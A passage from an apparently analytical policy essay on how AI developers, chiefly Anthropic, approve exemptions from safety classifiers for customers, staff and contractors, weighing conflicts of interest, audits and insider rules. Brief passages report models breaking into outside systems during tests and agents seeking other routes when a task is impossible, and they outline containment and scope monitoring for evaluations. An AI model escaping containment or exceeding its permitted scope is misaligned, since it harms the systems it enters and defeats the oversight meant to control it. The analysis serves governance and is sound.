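In Anthropic's largest known exemption, Constantin reports, a flag for internal use switched off the classifiers for some 50,000 contractors, though apparently nobody had decided to exempt them. A rule requiring approval for new users would not have prevented this. To catch that kind of mistake, a company would also have to require approval for changes to the systems an exemption covers.

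### Conflicts of interest

The people who approve exemptions, or their employers, have several interests unrelated to safety that give them reasons to say yes or no. Documents show that most of these interests exist, but not that any of them changed a decision.

| Interest | What is documented | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Exempted customers pay for access | Valuable customers get an easier review |
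| Finishing research | Some safety work needs models without classifiers | Approvers accept weak requests to meet a deadline |
| Getting on with colleagues | Nothing specific | Approvers hesitate to refuse people they work with |
| Advantage over competitors | Anthropic sells a security product and also approves other companies' security products | Anthropic delays or refuses a rival |
| The government's own needs | The US government reviews some applicants and also uses exempted models | Reviewers favor government agencies and their contractors |

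Anthropic acknowledges the commercial conflict in general terms, writing in its framework that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." The company was also planning to sell shares to the public in the fall of 2026, according to WDBO, an Orlando radio station. That plan gave it another reason to show growth.

The balance between revenue and fear of scandal probably depends on the applicant. A bank with thousands of employees brings in far more money than a freelance tester, but misuse of either account could embarrass the developer equally. A reviewer who cared only about the developer's interests would approve the bank and refuse the freelancer, even if both were equally trustworthy. This might help explain why individuals can't get the higher CVP tiers. Another, more innocent explanation is that freelancers, unlike a bank's testers,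 have no employer to supervise them.

The conflict over competitors is clearest when a security company wants to build a product on an exempted model. The company has to tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. Anthropic then decides whether the company may offer the product, even though Anthropic's own Claude Security may compete for the same customers. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has abused this position, and it has a reason not to, because a rejected company can take its business to OpenAI. Anthropic could reassure applicants by keeping the reviewers separate from the staff who develop Claude Security, but it hasn't said whether it does.

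The US government has more roles than any other party. It helps review applications for Specialized Access, and it helped Anthropic develop the LSVP. Its staff use Claude Gov without classifiers, and Anthropic notes that millions of people hold Secret or Top Secret clearances. Government red teams can apply to the CVP. The US government also tests the models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government center for AI standards and its British counterpart got access to the company's systems at various stages of development.

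There is a good argument for involving the government in reviews. Intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking company is a front, and regulators know who really runs a power grid. Anthropic can't learn either from a business registration number. But an agency that wants a capability for itself or a contractor may not be a neutral judge of who else should have it. Foreign applicants also have to worry about what their applications reveal to the US government. A European grid operator that applies for Specialized Access must describe the work it can't do with Red Team Access, which may show which attacks it has not yet been able to test against its own systems.

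How serious this is depends on three rules that Anthropic has not published: whether the government can veto an application, whether applicants learn the government's reasons, and whether an agency steps aside when its own team applies. Publishing them would not help an attacker.

### The case for leaving the decision to developers

A developer that approves the wrong person may face lawsuits, lost customers and questions from Congress. It also knows its models best. Its staff can see which requests the classifiers block by mistake, how approved users behave and what a new model can do that the last one couldn't. An outside body would need months to learn this, and it might take weeks to decide a case that a developer can settle in two days. For a hospital during a cyberattack, that delay could do more harm than a careless approval.

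Reputation sometimes outweighs the pressure to finish research. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks, and at the end of August it still hadn't resumed some of them. Constantin reports that the company's senior staff argued both for and against raising the estimate of the risk from misaligned models that summer, which suggests that not everyone defers to colleagues.

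But a developer would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. In its February report, Anthropic cited an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion compared with earlier forecasts. Suppose one exemption has a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to a disaster on that scale. The expected cost to the world is $1.38 million. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that, its own expected loss is $100,000. A contract that earned it $500,000 would then benefit the company, even though everyone else's expected loss would exceed that gain. Real probabilities are much harder to estimate, but the company's expected loss is smaller than the world's whenever the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

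The developer also faces consequences only if someone traces the harm back to the approval. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's own models went undetected for about three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out. Misuse of an exemption could be harder to trace, because the user may take the model's answers away and act on them months later.

Anthropic can judge better than a university how much Mythos would help someone culture a virus, but the university can better judge whether the applicant is reliable. The developer's expertise is therefore a stronger reason to let it set the limits on each model than to let it decide every case alone.

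### Two-person approval

The simplest check is to require a second person to approve each exemption. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it listed two-party authorization among the measures that protect its model weights from theft. It has not announced the same requirement for exemptions, although an exemption gives its holder much of what a thief would want from the weights.

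In the earlier vetting example, reviewers admitted one malicious applicant and wrongly refused about 500 honest ones. If two equally accurate, independent reviewers both had to approve each applicant, the expected number of malicious applicants admitted would fall to 0.1, but about 970 honest ones would be refused. The real benefit would be smaller, because both reviewers would probably look at the same forged document.

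Two-person approval makes more sense for staff exemptions, because there are fewer requests and a manager may want her own project to succeed. The second approver should come from outside her team and not report to the same manager. Otherwise the second approval may delay the request without adding much scrutiny.

### A committee like those for laboratory biosafety

Universities have a precedent for reviewing colleagues' risky work in their institutional biosafety committees. Current NIH rules require each committee to have at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. Members can't take part in approving a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, though they may answer the committee's questions about it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not let a research lead approve her own team's access to an unrestricted model.

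No large AI developer is publicly known to have a committee with outside members that reviews exemptions. Such a committee couldn't handle thousands of applications from security staff and wouldn't need to, but it could review the criteria, the largest customer exemptions and any internal use of a model without biological safeguards. Its weakness would be that the developer would probably choose the members, as universities do for their own committees, and could replace those who refused approval too often. Outside members would also need access to sensitive details about weapons and customers, which would limit who could serve.

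### Audits and reviews of the Risk Reports

Anthropic has promised to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its safety framework. This review doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were good. Version 3.4 of the framework contains no procedure for approving an exemption, so the reviewer may have nothing to check there. Staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but a manager who approves an exemption for her own team breaks none of its rules.

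A more useful audit would sample the approvals themselves. If 20 of 1,000 approvals lacked the required evidence, an auditor who read 100 files at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. This check would reveal careless reviewing but almost certainly miss a single skilled impostor whose documents looked genuine.

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe exemptions for biology, and external reviewers see nearly everything that Anthropic removes from the public version, including details on vetting. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development, not the one that covers exemptions. After its review, METR expected Anthropic to change the public text along the lines they had discussed.

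Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers exclude any organization with a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review, and everyone above them in their organization, also may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic has published no comparable rule for the employees who approve exemptions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can order a public or private review of a whole Risk Report or of particular sections, and it must approve the reviewer. It could order a review of the section on biological weapons, which would cover how Anthropic grants exemptions, though probably not individual cases. By mid-August it hadn't used this power. The Trust couldn't learn much about the CVP from such a review because, as Mowshowitz notes, the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats.

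Anthropic may soon have to arrange a full external review anyway. It must do so when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its automated R&D threshold and the report redacts information that matters for judging the risk. In its November securities filing, Anthropic treated the threshold as met, which may trigger this rule for the next report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could argue that the rule doesn't apply, because the day before the filing it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

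### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that never reach a report. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to host staff from four outside organizations, including METR, each with an agreed scope. Neither company is known to have asked these evaluators to examine exemptions.

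Embedded evaluators would be well placed to review exemptions, because they could read the approval files and ask reviewers to explain their decisions. But they depend on the company's cooperation. After an earlier pilot with several developers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public. A reader commented under the report that, according to one of its footnotes, companies could have left the process at any time without any announcement. An evaluator with that little protection might hesitate to criticize an exemption for one of the company's largest customers.

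## Whether insiders and outsiders meet the same criteria

The table compares the rules Anthropic has made public for four groups as of early December 2026. It uses Anthropic because that company has disclosed the most about its own staff and contractors, and CVP members represent its customers. Checking directly whether employees must meet the same conditions as customers would require access to Anthropic's approval files, which are not public.

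| | CVP customers | Employees | Contractors | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Published | Not published | Partly published | Not published |
| Stated need | Published | Not published | Not published | Partly published |
| Limits on tasks | Published | Partly published | Not published | Published |
| Credential controls | Published | Partly published | Not published | Partly published |
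| Monitoring | Published | Partly published | Partly published | Published |
| Expiry | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Approver | Partly published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Sanction | Published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

"Partly published" means Anthropic has described the rule incompletely or only for a narrower case. "Not published" means no rule appears to be public, though Anthropic may have one internally.

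The customers' column would be much emptier for biology, because Anthropic hasn't listed what scientists must prove to join the LSVP. Both "published" entries in the testers' column come from practices that cover only cyber evaluations, so an organization that tests what an unrestricted model knows about viruses would find far fewer published criteria.

### The rules developers write for other people's staff

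OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers how to control the customers' employees, so it seems fair to ask how well the two developers would meet those rules themselves. OpenAI asks biology customers about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program.

Anthropic could claim to meet the criterion for reporting channels. It has a policy for staff who want to report breaches of its safety framework, and in February 2026 it added more channels and a way to raise doubts informally. It could probably claim to meet the insider-risk criterion too. In October 2024 it planned clearance levels for employees, role-based permissions, an insider-threat program, and practice attacks that simulate a disloyal employee. But these plans were non-binding, and they mostly protect model weights and research secrets,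 which an employee doesn't have to steal to get a dangerous answer from an unrestricted model. The criteria also call for a named overseer, but no public document identifies anyone at Anthropic who tracks which staff use models without biological classifiers.

Anthropic's program requires background checks for a customer's red team and limits the team to 75 users. Anthropic hasn't published a similar limit for employees who work without classifiers, or said whether they undergo background checks.

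Anthropic planned rules for employee access to model weights that were much closer to what it now asks of customers. An employee would have to justify the request, get approval and confirm it with a hardware device, and the access would be temporary. Applying those rules to staff who use unrestricted models would fill three of the five gaps in the employees' column (need, expiry and approver).

It is harder to tell what OpenAI asks of its own biologists. A company of its size almost certainly has misconduct policies and some controls on insiders, but it is less clear whether it has a named person overseeing staff use of models without biological safeguards, as it asks its customers to have.

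The criteria differ most for contractors. If a CVP customer uses outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply to the program, which lets Anthropic vet the firm itself. On its own human-feedback platforms, Anthropic left vendors to vet about 50,000 people, whereas a Red Team customer may have 75 users. Those platforms were exempted by accident, but the missing classifiers would have been a smaller problem if Anthropic had vetted its vendors' workers as carefully as it vets a testing firm.

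### Reasons to treat employees differently

An AI developer knows far more about its employees than about outside applicants. Managers have interviewed each employee, probably checked her references, and see her work every day, whereas Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier in two days. An impostor on the staff would have to spend months deceiving colleagues who know the subject.

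An employee works on the developer's own systems, so the developer can inspect her laptop and search its logs without negotiating a data-retention clause. In 2026, for example, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It can't impose these controls on a customer's network.

If an employee misuses a model, the developer can dismiss her and perhaps sue. A customer who misuses one risks losing a useful product and, under some of OpenAI's contracts, having to pay OpenAI's legal costs. The threat of losing their job probably deters most people more.

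Some employees also need to use a model before its safeguards exist. Researchers have to test how dangerous a new model is to decide which safeguards it needs, and they have to use the model to finish building its classifiers. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Presumably some of that time went to this kind of work.

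### Reasons to hold them to the same standard

Job interviewers assess whether a candidate can train models or manage a sales team, not whether she has a reason to ask how to culture a pathogen, and an excellent, honest candidate may never have one. If an employee never has to describe her work, as a CVP applicant does, reviewers have nothing to compare her requests with.

Employees may also have access to stronger models than any customer does. Anthropic keeps Model 2 for internal use. Mowshowitz reports that it diagnosed 62.8% of a set of problems from the company's past research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. That test measures research skill, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Constantin adds that Model 2 hasn't been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. Model 2 seems like a poor candidate for looser rules because it is more capable and less tested.

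The threat of dismissal deters misuse only if employees expect to be caught. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's software samples very little of the company's plain internal question-and-answer traffic. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The expansion may not cover employees who type questions into a chat window, since they aren't running an agent.

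The case for leniency mostly doesn't apply to contractors, because they have an insider's access but the developer hasn't interviewed them, doesn't see them at work and can't discipline them except by ending the job. In May 2025 Anthropic said it would keep an inventory of its deployed models across surfaces, and that it tested whether safeguards worked consistently across its products. If it had counted the contractors' platforms among those surfaces, the tests might have revealed the missing classifiers within weeks.

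The arguments for leniency justify a lighter identity check for employees, and sometimes access to a model that no customer can use. They don't justify exempting employees from having to write down what they need and get approval from someone outside their team.

### Identical rules and equal assurance

A company can hold insiders and outsiders to the same standard with different rules, as long as each group's controls make misuse equally unlikely. A passport check, for example, would add almost nothing for someone who has worked at the company for five years. Anthropic's 2025 criterion for trusted users was based on the same idea. Another criterion in the same list took a similar approach to models running on a partner's systems, where the safeguards might differ but Anthropic still had to document how the model met the standard.

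Suppose, for illustration, that one approved customer in 10,000 is malicious and that monitoring misses a fifth of misusers. Then one customer in 50,000 misuses the model unnoticed. If hiring checks leave only one malicious employee in 45,000, monitoring of employees could miss nine in ten misusers and the rate of unnoticed misuse would be the same. The rules for employees could be much looser without making each employee riskier than a customer.

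If contractors included the same share of malicious people as customers but nobody monitored them, one contractor in 10,000 would misuse the model unnoticed, five times the rate for customers. In a group of 50,000, that would be about five people. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, so the real number was probably lower, but the review had gaps.

An outsider can check fairly easily whether two groups follow identical rules, but to check whether different rules provide equal assurance, she would need to know how often hiring fails and how much misuse the monitoring catches. Anthropic has published neither figure. GovAI considers the company's Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting," whereas Anthropic asks CVP applicants for evidence it can check independently.

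Identical rules make more sense where the danger doesn't depend on who the user is. An agent that escapes from a test can do the same damage whether an employee or an outside evaluator started it. The practices Anthropic announced in August for outside cyber evaluations apply to its own evaluations too, and they are fairly detailed:

- The agent runs in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and the tester verifies the setup before every evaluation.
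- Before the evaluation, the model itself looks for ways out of that environment under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other routes.
- Every prompt states the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not, since it may turn out to be false.
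- A monitor that knows the permitted scope watches the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the agent goes beyond it.

At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, so its own staff came under the stricter containment rules first.

These practices don't protect against a malicious person. An employee could follow them all and still copy a dangerous answer into a notebook.

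### One request from two biologists

Suppose a university virologist and a biologist on an AI developer's staff ask the same model how to grow a particular dangerous virus in large quantities. The virologist is developing a vaccine, while the biologist needs the model to produce a complete answer so he can check whether a new classifier blocks every part of it.

| Control | University biologist | Staff biologist | Must it match? |
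|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The developer checks her ID and affiliation | The developer has his personnel file | No |
| Written need and scope | This virus, for this vaccine | This virus, for this classifier test | Yes |
| Approval | The developer, after her university agrees | Someone outside his team | Yes, in independence |
| Login | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Yes |
| Laboratory oversight | A biosafety committee, where the rules require one | None, if he does no laboratory work | No |
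| Model | A released model | Possibly an unreleased one | No |
| Monitoring | Someone compares her requests with her project | Someone compares his requests with his test plan | Yes, in strength |
| Storage of the answer | Restricted to the project team | Restricted to the project team | Yes |
| End date | When the project ends | When the test ends | Yes |
| Sanction | Suspension, then removal | Suspension, then dismissal | Only the suspension |

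The controls that must be the same for insiders and outsiders are mostly those that limit damage after the model has answered. The protocol is equally dangerous whoever requested it, and a thief would get the same text from either person's laptop. Controls can differ if they depend on what the developer already knows about the person or on what the person plans to do with the answer.

It would be a mistake to relax the written-need requirement because of either biologist's standing, since being a scientist or an employee doesn't prove a peaceful purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development."

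The staff biologist may need closer monitoring than the virologist. If the virologist suddenly asks about an unrelated toxin, the question stands out. But the biologist's job may involve asking hundreds of alarming questions about many pathogens, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from a flag on any one of them. The reviewer needs the biologist's test plan and time to look for questions that aren't in it.

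Writing down what he needs might also show that he doesn't have to see the model's answers. A program could send the questions to the unrestricted model, pass the answers to the classifier and show him only the scores. He would have to read an answer only if the classifier let it through. The virologist can't work this way, because she needs the protocol itself.

### What researchers and policy groups propose

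Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue why this use is safe. Their guide, published by the research organization Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers one format for three sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the guide, all three already require developers to manage the risks of internal use and report on them.

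Under this proposal, developers would share information about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence. That seems sensible, because a public list of weak points would help a disloyal employee. A regulator could also compare a developer's rules for staff with its rules for customers, which the public can't do. But the proposal only sets a reporting standard, so the developer would still choose who gets access. The guide also allows most reports to focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model, and such a report could easily omit contractors who work with an older one.

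Anthropic itself recommends that developers show that malicious employees would gain no significant help toward a catastrophe, which is in one respect more ambitious. Mowshowitz thinks security good enough to prevent the theft of model weights might also deal with internal misuse. But in August he judged that Anthropic was not close to completing its planned measures, which include logs meant to reveal disloyal insiders.

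The vouching scheme that Feldman and colleagues proposed for biology tools relies on an institution to vouch for a researcher and on a separate company to decide whether to believe it. The scheme would be hard to apply to a developer's own employees, because the developer would fill both roles. An outside reviewer could take over one of them, at least for the few employees who need unrestricted help with pathogens.

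A much easier step would be for Anthropic to publish how many employees and contractors can use its models without biological classifiers. In February, it gave approximate numbers for most of its exempted customers, and a similar figure for staff would be of little use to an attacker. To produce it, the company would have to count everyone with such access, including contractors on platforms it had overlooked.
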